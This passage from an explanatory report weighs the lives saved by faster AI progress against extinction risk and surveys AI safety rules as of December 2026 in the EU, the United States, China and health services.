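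Delay has downsides too. About 60 million people die each year. If getting a more capable AI a year earlier would prevent 1% of one year's deaths, it would save 600,000 lives, which equals the expected deaths from an extinction risk of about one in 14,000. Someone who counts only people alive today might therefore accept a risk thousands of times higher than Russell's limit, though still thousands of times lower than 20%. Counting future generations as well would make the acceptable risk much lower.

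The choice therefore depends heavily on whether a given system could cause a disaster of this kind, and on who has the burden of proof. Yudkowsky and Soares would make developers prove that it could not. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such a disaster is speculative, and that drastic restrictions could themselves do harm. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried their method on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and found that it still works under such high uncertainty, although the evidence is then mostly theory rather than measurements. They add that an inability to understand a highly advanced AI "may itself be a useful thing to understand". For example, an official who can't explain why a system is safe learns that approving it would be a gamble.

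### What the law required by December 2026

As of December 2026, no law in force in the European Union, the United States or Britain required AI developers to wait for a mature science, meet a numerical limit on extinction risk, or obtain a general licence before releasing a frontier model. None required executives to show that they understood such a model.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a safety case. Since August 2025, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Companies that follow a voluntary code of practice also explain in a report why they consider the remaining risks acceptable, but they choose the criteria themselves. Stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, which include many medical devices, were due to apply from August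 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It does not give the state power to approve or refuse a release. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

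China has something closer to a licence. Under rules from 2023, companies must complete a security assessment and register a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion before they offer it to the public. A technical document from 2024 requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be acceptable. Much of this concerns political content, and a 90% pass mark would be useless for catastrophic risks.

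Hospitals have had more specific duties than AI companies. American hospitals must assess the risks to their electronic patient records, and that assessment would cover an AI agent that can read them. In England, health service standards require both the manufacturer of clinical software and the organisation that installs it to produce a clinical safety case, supervised by a qualified clinician. The software that carries laboratory results would need a safety case whether a person or an agent wrote the code.
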